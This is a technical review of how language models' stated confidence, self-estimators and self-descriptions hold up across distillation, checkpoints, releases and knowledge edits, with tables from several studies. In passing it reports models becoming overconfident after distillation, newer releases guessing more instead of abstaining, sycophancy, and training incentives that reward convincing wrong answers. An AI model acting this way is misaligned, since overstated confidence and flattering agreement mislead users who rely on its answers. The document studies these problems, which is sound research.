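When recalibration takes too many resources, it helps to know how much coverage an old threshold could lose after an update. In *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, Dubey and Huo (2026) derive an upper limit on this loss for systems in which institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. The limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the new model's prediction error, so cutting a small error to a quarter would roughly halve it. Their experiments on real language models tested training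 and answering separately, so they give no direct evidence of how close actual losses come to the limit.

### Distillation from a teacher that has seen the answer

A threshold is outside the model, so a developer can replace it without further training, but an update can directly change the confidence the model states in its output. One increasingly common kind of update is on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) writes an answer and a teacher assigns probabilities to each token of that answer. In these experiments, the teacher is the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

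Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that self-distillation teaches overconfidence when the teacher is given the solution and the student is not. If each answer ends with a confidence from 0 to 1, the teacher's is justifiably close to 1, and the student learns to give the same number without the solution. A student that solves a problem in three of eight attempts should give a confidence of about 0.38, but its training target is close to 1. The self-distillation that protects old facts avoids this mismatch because its teacher is given no more information than the student.

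*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports a related effect, that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty in a model's written reasoning on mathematics problems.

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called CaOPD. The student attempts each training question eight times, and an automatic checker marks the attempts. The share of correct attempts replaces the confidence number, both in the student's answer and in the example the teacher sees. Distillation otherwise proceeds as usual. The current version of the student makes new attempts throughout training, so the target rises as the student improves, unlike labels that describe only the model as it was before training.

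To test repeated updates, they trained Qwen3-8B first on tool use (choosing and calling software functions) and then on chemistry questions. The table shows its chemistry results. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUC, it gives no credit for ties, so a model that always states the same confidence scores 0 instead of 0.5.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE | Ranking score |
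|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 89.7 | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| Ordinary distillation, chemistry only | 49.1 | 97.2 | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| Ordinary distillation, tool use then chemistry | 46.2 | 96.8 | 0.513 | 0.230 |
| CaOPD, chemistry only | 50.0 | 38.2 | 0.266 | 0.599 |
| CaOPD, tool use then chemistry | 48.6 | 43.8 | 0.126 | 0.662 |

After both rounds of ordinary distillation, the model kept most of its gain in accuracy but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. With CaOPD, the ECE was 0.126 and accuracy was slightly higher. This difference is strong evidence that training on measured success makes a model's stated confidence more accurate.

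The results are weaker evidence that sequential updates caused the problem, as Zhang and colleagues suggest with the term "calibration forgetting". The error was 0.587 before any distillation and 0.486 after training on chemistry alone. An earlier round of tool-use training raised that second figure by only 0.027, to 0.513. The ranking score changed more, falling from 0.387 to 0.230.

The paper's claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse also needs qualifying. Confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, subject and distillation method compared, but accuracy rose more, so the gap narrowed every time. The models were already overconfident, and distillation did not fully correct this. With another version of the method, which builds the teacher's prompt from the student's own successful attempts, Qwen3-8B reached 80.6% accuracy on chemistry with an error of only 0.157. CaOPD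 reduced the error to 0.141.

CaOPD's benefit varied by model when the order of training was reversed and the test was tool use. After ordinary distillation, Qwen3-8B stated almost total certainty about everything and had a ranking score of 0, which CaOPD raised to 0.51. For Olmo-3-7B, CaOPD barely changed the calibration error (0.285, compared with 0.294) because the model went from overconfident to underconfident. It was right 68% of the time but gave an average confidence of 43%.

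Confidence training in one subject carried over only partly to another. After CaOPD training on tool use alone, Qwen3-8B's confidence had an error of 0.358 on chemistry, well below the 0.599 after ordinary distillation. But the ranking scores were almost identical, at 0.348 and 0.353. The model had become less sure of its chemistry answers in general without getting better at picking out the wrong ones.

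A similar question remains open for distillation into smaller models. Lin and colleagues found no study that tested whether a distilled agent can predict its success on whole multi-step tasks when it works from its own earlier actions.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on tool use and then on chemistry, but afterwards tested it only on chemistry. They did not check whether the confidence it had learned for tool use was still accurate.

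## Self-estimates trained once and used on later versions of a model

Refitting a threshold after an update, or retraining a model on its own success rate, requires questions with known answers. Developers could skip this work if a confidence estimator, trained once, kept tracking the model's knowledge as it changed. Wang and colleagues call this property persistent calibration, and they tested it by training estimators on early checkpoints of three open models and then using them on later ones.

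### Why old confidence looks accurate

Successive checkpoints of a model mostly get the same questions right, so an estimator that has only learned how hard each question is will score well on every checkpoint.

Wang and colleagues took an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers and assigned the same scores to later checkpoints' answers to the same questions. The copied scores did not depend on the later checkpoints or their answers, but their AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.85.

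Unrelated models also tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how the accuracy of models from several companies varied between academic subjects. After allowing for measurement noise, they estimated that only about 4% of this variation was specific to a particular model. A model could therefore predict most of its own strengths and weaknesses from what AI models in general are good at.

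The AUC can also stay good when the model has changed seriously. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict from a model's internal states how often it would solve a given problem. One network, trained on an early checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B, had an AUC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one. They concluded that the link between internal states and success doesn't depend on the particular weights.

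They then added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, which lowered its average success rate from 50% to 29%. Their method predicted a fall from 52% to only 46%, so its estimate for the damaged model was far too high. The network trained on the undamaged checkpoint still ranked problems almost as well as before, with its AUC falling from 0.79 to 0.76, because the damaged model still did better on easy problems than on hard ones.

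### Questions that only one version gets right

Wang and colleagues test confidence on a knowledge contrast set, which contains the questions that one checkpoint in a pair answers correctly and the other answers incorrectly. The difficulty of a question can't explain why only one checkpoint got it right. Confidence copied from one checkpoint to the other is the same for both answers, so its AUC on this set is exactly 0.5.

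Contrast sets are larger than the change in overall accuracy suggests. Between 40% and 100% of the first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, rose from 59.5% to 65.6%. Over that period, the model started answering 527 of the 4,960 questions correctly and stopped answering 226 others correctly. Those 226 questions can be used to check whether confidence falls when a model forgets something.

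Choosing questions by their outcome distorts calibration. Suppose two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and each reports 80% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated. But exactly one of them is right on every question in the contrast set, so each is right only half the time there and appears overconfident by 30 points. Wang and colleagues correct for this by converting the first checkpoint's confidence p₁ to

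p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

and the second's in the same way. The top of the fraction is the chance that the first checkpoint is right and the second wrong, and the bottom adds the chance of the reverse. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the two chances are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives 0.73 and 0.27.

The formula treats the two checkpoints' results as independent, although one checkpoint was developed from the other. Wang and colleagues also tried a conversion fitted to the test data and found the same main pattern.

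An estimator can also score well on a contrast set by always giving later checkpoints higher confidence, since they are usually more accurate, without using any information about individual facts. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a balanced measure. It compares the two checkpoints' confidences for each question, giving equal weight to facts the later checkpoint had gained and facts it had lost. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the correct answer had the higher confidence, and chance is 50%.

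### Early estimators on later checkpoints

The experiments used Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. For the Olmo models, Wang and colleagues trained estimators on checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through the first stage of pretraining and tested them on checkpoints from 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, which had six checkpoints, they trained on the first three and tested on the last three. TriviaQA and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* each supplied about 5,000 training questions and 5,000 test questions.

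One method measured agreement by searching for ten likely answers and adding up their probabilities instead of counting random samples. It involves no training, so it has no learned weights that could go out of date.

The trained estimators were small LoRAs that made a checkpoint rate an answer from 0 to 9. Wang and colleagues then attached the same LoRA to later checkpoints. To see how much better an estimator could do, they trained others directly on the test checkpoints, using separate questions. To train such an estimator, a developer would need to collect newly graded answers after each update.

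The table gives AUCs, first on all questions and then on the contrast sets. The last column is for a rule that bases confidence only on how late the checkpoint is.

| Model and questions | Agreement | Trained on earlier checkpoints | Trained on tested checkpoints | Later is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.884 → 0.733 | 0.880 → 0.748 | 0.890 → 0.795 | 0.530 → 0.627 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.873 → 0.741 | 0.871 → 0.821 | 0.888 → 0.855 | 0.540 → 0.633 |
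| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.897 → 0.823 | 0.834 → 0.806 | 0.901 → 0.840 | 0.547 → 0.783 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.886 → 0.760 | 0.834 → 0.759 | 0.890 → 0.825 | 0.549 → 0.735 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.903 → 0.808 | 0.860 → 0.688 | 0.898 → 0.827 | 0.548 → 0.712 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.893 → 0.754 | 0.860 → 0.757 | 0.894 → 0.840 | 0.549 → 0.653 |

The usual test, on all questions, can miss a large difference, as Marin's results on Jeopardy show. Agreement scored 0.886 on all questions, almost as high as an estimator trained on the tested checkpoints (0.890), but on the contrast set it scored much lower than that estimator (0.760 against 0.825).

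Even 0.760 overstates how well agreement tracked individual facts, because the "later is better" rule scored 0.735. The balanced measure removes the advantage of that rule. On this measure, agreement gave the right answer higher confidence in 67% of comparisons, compared with 70% for the estimator trained on earlier checkpoints and 73% for the one trained on the tested checkpoints.

Across all six rows, the balanced figures were 63% to 68% for agreement, 61% to 74% for the early estimators and 67% to 75% for those trained on the tested checkpoints. So all three methods respond to changes in what a model knows, but none does so reliably. Even the estimators trained on the current checkpoint were wrong in at least about a quarter of the comparisons.

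The early estimators stayed better calibrated on later checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B than on those of Marin. Their expected calibration error (ECE) on all questions was below 0.04 for Olmo. For Marin, it was 0.083 on TriviaQA and 0.129 on Jeopardy, compared with less than 0.03 for estimators trained on the tested checkpoints.

Rescaling the scores corrects only the calibration, because it keeps them in the same order. When Wang and colleagues fitted a correction to the agreement scores, the ECE of Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA fell from 0.069 to below 0.02, but its contrast-set AUC barely changed, from 0.733 to 0.734.

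### Knowing the model or knowing the answer

In a contrast set, both checkpoints get the same question but usually give different answers. An estimator could therefore do well by picking the more plausible answer, without detecting anything about the checkpoint that gave it.

Wang and colleagues tested for this by having an early checkpoint rate the later checkpoints' answers. For Marin on Jeopardy, the early checkpoint rated those answers better than the later checkpoints did. An estimator attached to the early checkpoint scored 0.843 on the contrast set. The same estimator scored 0.759 when attached to the later checkpoints, and an estimator trained on the later checkpoints scored 0.825.

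Different checkpoints tend to make different mistakes, so a third checkpoint may rate the correct answer as more plausible than another checkpoint's error, even if it would not have produced the correct answer itself.

In three of the six cases, the trained estimator did no better on the later checkpoints than this older judge. Agreement outperformed the equivalent baseline in five of the six. There is therefore fairly good evidence that confidence based on agreement follows a model's own changing knowledge, but the evidence for trained estimators is mixed.

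### What several checkpoints add

The early estimators in the table learned from three checkpoints at once. Training on several checkpoints may lead an estimator to use signals they share rather than a quirk of one. To measure the benefit, Wang and colleagues trained other estimators on only the last of the three.

For Marin on Jeopardy, training on three checkpoints instead of one raised the contrast-set AUC from 0.562 to 0.759 and the balanced figure from 62% to 70%. For the Olmo models, the AUC rose by at most 3 points, and for Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA it didn't rise.

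Marin's improvement on TriviaQA, from 0.642 to 0.806, was almost as large as the one on Jeopardy, but the balanced figure stayed at 61%. The reported averages imply that the estimator trained on one checkpoint favoured the right answer about 60% of the time when the later version was right and 62% when the earlier one was. After training on three checkpoints, these figures were about 82% and 41%. The estimator had mostly learned to rate later versions higher, which is sensible for Marin overall but made it worse than chance at detecting what the model had forgotten.

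Training on several checkpoints provides more graded answers and also exposes the estimator to several sets of weights. Wang and colleagues tested these two factors separately on Olmo 3 7B and concluded that the weights mattered more. The balanced scores on Jeopardy are too close to confirm this. Training on several sets of weights with one checkpoint's answers gave 76%, while training on one set of weights with several checkpoints' answers gave 75%. The full method also gave 75%, and training a separate estimator for each checkpoint gave 74%.

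How a confidence estimator produces its score also seems to affect whether it still works after an update. Liu and colleagues also tried a LoRA, trained on an early Olmo checkpoint, and its AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.57 on the final one. They argue that a LoRA goes out of date because it adjusts weights that later training changes. Wang and colleagues' LoRAs faced the same problem but held up much better. They report that it was crucial to use each checkpoint's existing output layer instead of training a separate one for confidence and reusing it on later checkpoints.

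### Forward and backward

Estimators work much better on later checkpoints than on earlier ones. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues found these AUCs on all questions:

| Trained on | Tested at 10% of training | Tested at 100% of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% checkpoint | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| 100% checkpoint | 0.671 | 0.885 |

The estimator trained at the 10% checkpoint worked well at the final checkpoint, even though the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. The estimator trained at the final checkpoint was only slightly better there and much worse at the 10% checkpoint.

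Wang and colleagues suggest that signals of knowledge accumulate during pretraining and tend to persist. An estimator trained on an early checkpoint can use only the signals present at that point, most of which remain in later checkpoints. If the estimator is trained on a late checkpoint instead, it may use signals that are missing from the early one.

To look for evidence of this, they trained ten estimators on each checkpoint from different random starting points and compared the internal states they produced. These states varied more on later checkpoints in every layer, as expected if later checkpoints offer more signals to choose from. This is weak support, because the measure would also rise if a model's internal states grew larger during training.

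The asymmetry helps developers, who need old estimators to work on new models. But the scores cover all questions, where copied confidence also does well, so they don't show that the estimator followed changes in individual facts.

In another test, Wang and colleagues trained one estimator on two checkpoints at once, with correct labels for the earlier checkpoint and random labels for the later one. Its AUC generally collapsed on the later checkpoint but was unharmed on the earlier one. This shows that an estimator can be excellent on the version used to check it and useless on the next. It doesn't show that such estimators are common, since ordinary training wouldn't aim for this result.

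### Judges outside the model

An estimator can be separate from the model it assesses. In an early example, *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) found that answer probabilities from a separate model ranked a model's answers better than the confidence the model itself stated. Such an estimator is appealing for a product that changes often, because updating the product's model doesn't change the estimator.

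Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained such a judge from Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. On exam questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, its AUC was 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a judge trained only on Llama's answers. They argue that predicting correctness is a general skill and that a model has little or no special insight into its own answers.

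One of their comparisons is weaker support for this than it seems. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answered about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well as either model, and their similar scores are little evidence of which had the better insight.

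Wang and colleagues tested Xiao and colleagues' judge on their own contrast sets, showing it only the question and the answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the judge was about as good as an estimator trained on the tested checkpoints (0.808 against 0.795 on TriviaQA, and 0.849 against 0.855 on Jeopardy). For the two stronger models, it scored 8 to 14 points lower than that estimator.

Their explanation is that the judge can often answer the question itself, so it can mark an answer right or wrong without any information about the model that gave it. Qwen3-8B could answer fewer of the questions in the stronger models' contrast sets, so the judge had less knowledge to use there. If a model keeps improving and its judge doesn't, the judge will become less useful as the model starts to answer harder questions.

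Part of the gap arose because the judge had no information about which checkpoint had given an answer, so it couldn't favour the later ones. On the balanced measure, where favouring them doesn't help, the judge trailed by only 3 to 6 points and did about as well as agreement. A developer could also use a stronger model as the judge, unless the developer's own model was already the strongest.

### When the subject changes too

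Updates often bring a model into a new field, so the questions as well as the weights may differ from those an estimator was trained on. Wang and colleagues tested this with 2,719 biomedical questions, using estimators trained on general knowledge. The advantage of training on the tested checkpoints largely disappeared. For Olmo 3 7B with TriviaQA training, the contrast-set AUC was 0.691 for the estimator trained on the tested checkpoints and 0.680 for the one trained on earlier checkpoints. For Marin with Jeopardy training, the corresponding AUCs were 0.539 and 0.694.

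Some of the advantage remained on the full set of biomedical questions. Marin's estimator trained with TriviaQA on the tested checkpoints had an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.739 for the early estimator.

Failed transfer can't explain the whole drop. Agreement requires no training, and its contrast-set AUC for Olmo 3 7B was still much lower on biomedical questions than on TriviaQA (0.602 against 0.733). More than a third of the biomedical questions asked for any one item from a list. A model that had learned several correct items would split its probability among them and so appear unsure.

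Other studies have found that trained estimators become less accurate when applied to new subjects. In *U-Space* (2026), probes trained to predict correctness lost 10 to 22 points of AUC when moved to a different benchmark, while a much simpler probe based on average internal states lost only 1 to 4 points. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that a signal that transfers well to one field can perform close to chance in another. A developer who adds medical documents to a general model would therefore need to test the old estimator on medical questions, even if it still works on everything else.

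### Descriptions that keep up with behaviour

A model's description of its own behaviour can go out of date in the same way as a confidence estimate. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this for sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and refusals in *Introspective Coupling*. They did not test whether models could tell which facts they knew, so the results apply to factual self-knowledge only by analogy.

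In one task, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A", then asked it how its answer would change if they removed the hint. If the model answered A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that its answer would change to B. They collected explanations like this from the original model's behaviour and trained the model on them.

Training also changes the model's behaviour. The model might start answering B whether or not it sees the hint. The correct explanation would then be that the hint makes no difference to its answer, but the training label would still describe the old behaviour.

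To limit such changes, they minimised

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ × E[KL(p_original(y | x) ‖ p_current(y | x))]

where E stands for an average over examples. The first part trains the model to give explanation e when asked question q about its behaviour. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty for answering ordinary prompts x differently from the original model, much like the one that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts.

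The model's behaviour still shifted somewhat, and its explanations shifted with it. Guo and colleagues looked at cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. The trained model's explanation fitted its new behaviour in 79% of these cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories and 63% for refusals, even though it was not trained on any labels based on that behaviour. The researchers call this effect introspective coupling.

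Without the penalty, explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to describe, the researchers also trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the trained model's behaviour in the hint task. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the trained model explaining itself.

In a further experiment, the researchers copied internal activations from one prompt to another and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. The explanation therefore seems to draw on some of the same internal states as the answer, which is close to what Lindsey means by a grounded self-report.

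### How close the labels have to be

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on how well the training labels fit the model's current behaviour. To test this, they generated new labels at every training step and made a chosen share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right and collapsed at 60% or below. The model had drifted equally far from its original behaviour in all these runs, so the difference in coupling came from the accuracy of the labels rather than the amount of drift.

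The 70% figure comes from one model and one task, so it probably isn't a general threshold. The researchers used a learning rate five times their usual one for this experiment, because the wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate.

Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with this. They replaced all of Qwen's labels with ones from Llama 3.1 8B but kept the penalty that held Qwen to its own behaviour. The trained Qwen behaved like Llama only about 55% of the time, so many of the labels must have been wrong for it. Its explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's labels follow a consistent pattern, which may make them less harmful than random errors.

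Two other results don't fit the proposal. Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from its labels, but its explanations then matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour by a wider margin. With LoRA, the effect appeared at ranks of 96 and above but not at 80 or below, even though behaviour drifted less than in full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' confidence estimators had a rank of 8. The two methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but these experiments give developers no reason to expect the same effect from a small LoRA.

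### Explanations after further training

Deployed models also change for reasons unrelated to self-description, so Guo and colleagues combined explanation training with other training data. They added real user conversations or warm, empathetic replies in the hint task, and web text or direct refusals in the refusal task. Each addition changed the model's behaviour, and in all four cases its explanations matched the new behaviour better than the original behaviour. The two kinds of training ran together in these tests, so a model that learned to explain itself first and was updated months later might not do as well.

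The closest they came to new facts was a set of nonsense science questions, such as which label an invented classification gives to an invented crystal. They trained the model to answer these questions but never to explain its answers. It then correctly described the effect of a hint for 90.5% of the questions it had learned and 79.8% of similar questions it had never seen. This required the model to predict what it would answer without the hint, but not to judge whether that answer was correct.

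Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned each of four models on records of its own behaviour, such as how often it gave in when a user disagreed. The models became better at predicting the behaviour covered in training, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement did not extend broadly to other behaviours.

Guo and colleagues' models predicted a single answer to a prompt they were given, while many of the predictions in Blandfort and Pawar's study were about rates across a range of situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to read out an answer it is already computing, but that no single computation contains a rate. Without training in self-prediction, their models showed almost no special knowledge of themselves. When a model was given the exact test questions, its predictions about itself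 had a correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour, and its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28).

Guo and colleagues' approach might extend to knowledge, because whether a model can answer a particular question is closer to the single-prompt case. A model could learn to predict whether it would give the same answer if asked again, the test of honest expression that Yona and colleagues proposed. The labels would come entirely from the model's behaviour. Correctness is harder to predict because it also depends on the world. If a company replaces its chief executive, a model can keep giving the old name and accurately predict that it will, even though the answer is now wrong.

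## Successive releases of deployed models

In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with Gemini 4 Argon, a model four weeks older. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon scored nine points higher on the firm's overall index and answered 58% of a set of factual questions correctly, ten percentage points more than Argon. But Carbon guessed more often. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 11%, compared with 4% for Argon.

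### How often a new version guesses

The questions come from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model does not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

Out of 100 questions, Carbon answered 58 correctly and about 5 wrongly, and declined most of the other 37. Argon answered 48 correctly and 2 wrongly, and declined most of the other 50. About 93% of Carbon's answers were right, compared with 96% of Argon's.

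The rate doesn't measure self-knowledge directly, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Carbon may be worse at telling which questions it can answer, or it may need less confidence before it answers. It gave ten more right answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones, but Argon may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

New knowledge alone would not produce this pattern. If Carbon had learned the answers to ten questions that Argon declined, and had otherwise behaved the same, its two wrong answers would be out of 42 questions instead of 52. Its rate would be 5%, not 11%.

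Both models ran at "high" effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons. Artificial Analysis ran the 3,000 questions only once, but with that many questions the margin of error on the seven-point gap is about two points.

The choice of questions matters more. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon's rate as 15% in September, on an older version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) then removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. On the new version, 1.1, Argon's rate was 4%, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell only from 51% to 50%. The change in Argon's rate between versions was larger than the gap between Argon and Carbon, so only results from the same version are comparable.

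Three other pairs of releases show that the rate can rise or fall substantially. The figures come from *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the same firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The OpenAI models all ran at maximum effort.

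| Older → newer model | Test version | Hallucination rate | Accuracy (points) | Overall index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | older | 88% → 50% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | older | 92% → 51% | +4 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon → Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 4% → 11% | +10 | +9 |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 | 50% → 59% | – | +5 |

A buyer who looked only at the overall index would have missed these changes, because the index gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Carbon's ten extra points of accuracy raised its index score by one point, and its extra guessing lowered the score by about a third of a point.

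Google and OpenAI have not published what they changed in training between these releases, so outsiders can't attribute the differences to new knowledge. A developer can also change how training rewards "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal, which gives laboratories a reason to build models that try to answer every question. A tester could separate the two causes by making both versions answer every question and state their confidence. If the newer version's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as the older version's did, the newer version would only have become more willing to guess.

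### Products that change every few weeks or hours

These replacements now come quickly. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis counts Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Constantin reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days.

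Coding tools can change faster still. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company Cursor described Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next change to the code. Cursor released new versions several times a day and trained each one on users' responses to the one before. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

Tab also has to judge when to suggest nothing, which is a form of abstention. In the company's example, training gives 0.75 points for a suggestion the user accepts, deducts 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gives 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for a suggestion is

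0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training labels stay current because they come from users' responses to the version in use. One new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Acceptance is a check that users make after release. That is reasonable for code, because a programmer can often see at once whether a suggestion is useful. But someone who asks a chatbot for the name of a company's CEO usually can't tell whether the answer is right, so training on acceptance would reward convincing answers, including wrong ones.

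### Rules that rely on the old version's confidence

Many products use a model's confidence to decide how to handle a question. Suppose a support system answers from memory when confidence is at least 90%, searches the web when it is between 60% and 90%, and passes the case to a person when it is lower. The company then installs a new version that is no more accurate but reports higher confidence. Questions that used to get 80% now get 92%, so the system answers them from memory instead of searching. Those that used to get 50% now get 65%, so it searches instead of passing them to a person, even though a test of the model's accuracy would show no change.

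An unwarranted rise in the model's confidence is harder to notice than an unwarranted drop, because it shortens the queue, which looks like an improvement. A drop makes the queue longer, and staff see that within a day.

The company's own records may not help much, because staff check the cases that the system passes to them, and nearly all of these are questions on which the model was unsure. To find out whether the confident answers are still right, the company also has to send staff a random sample of them. Searching more often isn't a complete safeguard either, since Anand found that edits can change how a model weighs a document against its memory.

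A model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, is another estimate of what the model knows. Google gave January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*. Developers can put such a date in the model's instructions, and a model can also learn to state one during training. An update may leave either statement out of date. For example, Slocum and colleagues' model sometimes cited its old cutoff when asked about an event it had since learned about.

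A cutoff date that is too recent is more dangerous than one that is too old, which mostly causes unnecessary refusals and searches. Suppose a product searches the web only for events after the cutoff, and the developer moves that date from January to June when it installs a new version. The product would then answer questions about May from the model's memory. But training data that ends in June probably contains little about May, because people keep writing about an event for months or years.

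A single cutoff date also can't describe what a model knows after its developer has edited it, because the model may know about one appointment made in August and nothing else that happened after January.

### Edits that later training removes

Developers often edit a fact and later fine-tune the same model for an unrelated purpose. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether the edits last. They replaced 50 facts that a model knew with false ones, then fine-tuned the model. The training data excluded any text that shared key words with the edits, to avoid contradicting them. They also tracked 100 unedited facts.

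After they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general instructions, the survival rates were:

| Editing method | Edited facts that survived (%) | Unedited facts that survived (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning a single layer | 63.4 | 83.1 |
| MALMEN | 81.5 | 81.7 |

MALMEN, like MEND, trains a separate network to compute the edits. Its edits lasted about as well as the facts the model already had, but with only 50 edited facts, its advantage over single-layer fine-tuning is barely larger than would be expected by chance. The model also lost nearly a fifth of its unedited facts, and Wen and Zhang report that most of this loss occurred during editing, before the later fine-tuning began.

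GPT-2 XL was more confident in facts edited with ROME than in unedited facts, but the edited facts survived further training less well. The average probability of a new answer was above 99% right after an edit, compared with about 60% for the correct answers to unedited questions. Wen and Zhang suggest that a model learns ordinary facts from many different sentences and stores them across several layers, while ROME writes a fact into one layer using a single phrasing.

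One of their edits made the model name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, with a probability of 99.2%. After two training passes through unrelated web text, the most likely answer was "Intel", at 24.7%, followed by "Nokia". The model had lost the new answer without recovering the old one. Its lower confidence would at least have been a warning to anyone who measured it again.

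Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, edited models with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned them on 170,000 commonsense questions. The table shows how often the models gave the new answer after 1,000 edits on the ZsRE questions.

| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
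| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

No simple rule predicts which edits will last. Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of those in Llama 2. In GPT-2 XL, it left MEMIT's edits in place but removed most of AlphaEdit's. A developer therefore has to test the particular combination of model, editing method and training.

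The two studies seem to disagree about whether freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning protects the edits. Wen and Zhang found that it helped in GPT-2 XL, where edited facts survived as well as unedited ones when only the layers after the 40th of 48 were trained. Cheng and colleagues report that it did harm in Llama 2, where 72 of 100 AlphaEdit edits worked after training only the unedited layers, compared with 98 after training every layer.

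That 98% is probably a mistake. The study's main results give 98% for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, but 61% for Llama 2. The corresponding figures for 1,000 edits show the same mismatch. Compared with the main results for Llama 2, leaving the edited layers unchanged preserved 11 percentage points more of the edits in the smaller set and 3 points more in the larger one. With this correction, the studies would agree on the direction of the effect, though the benefit in Llama 2 was small.

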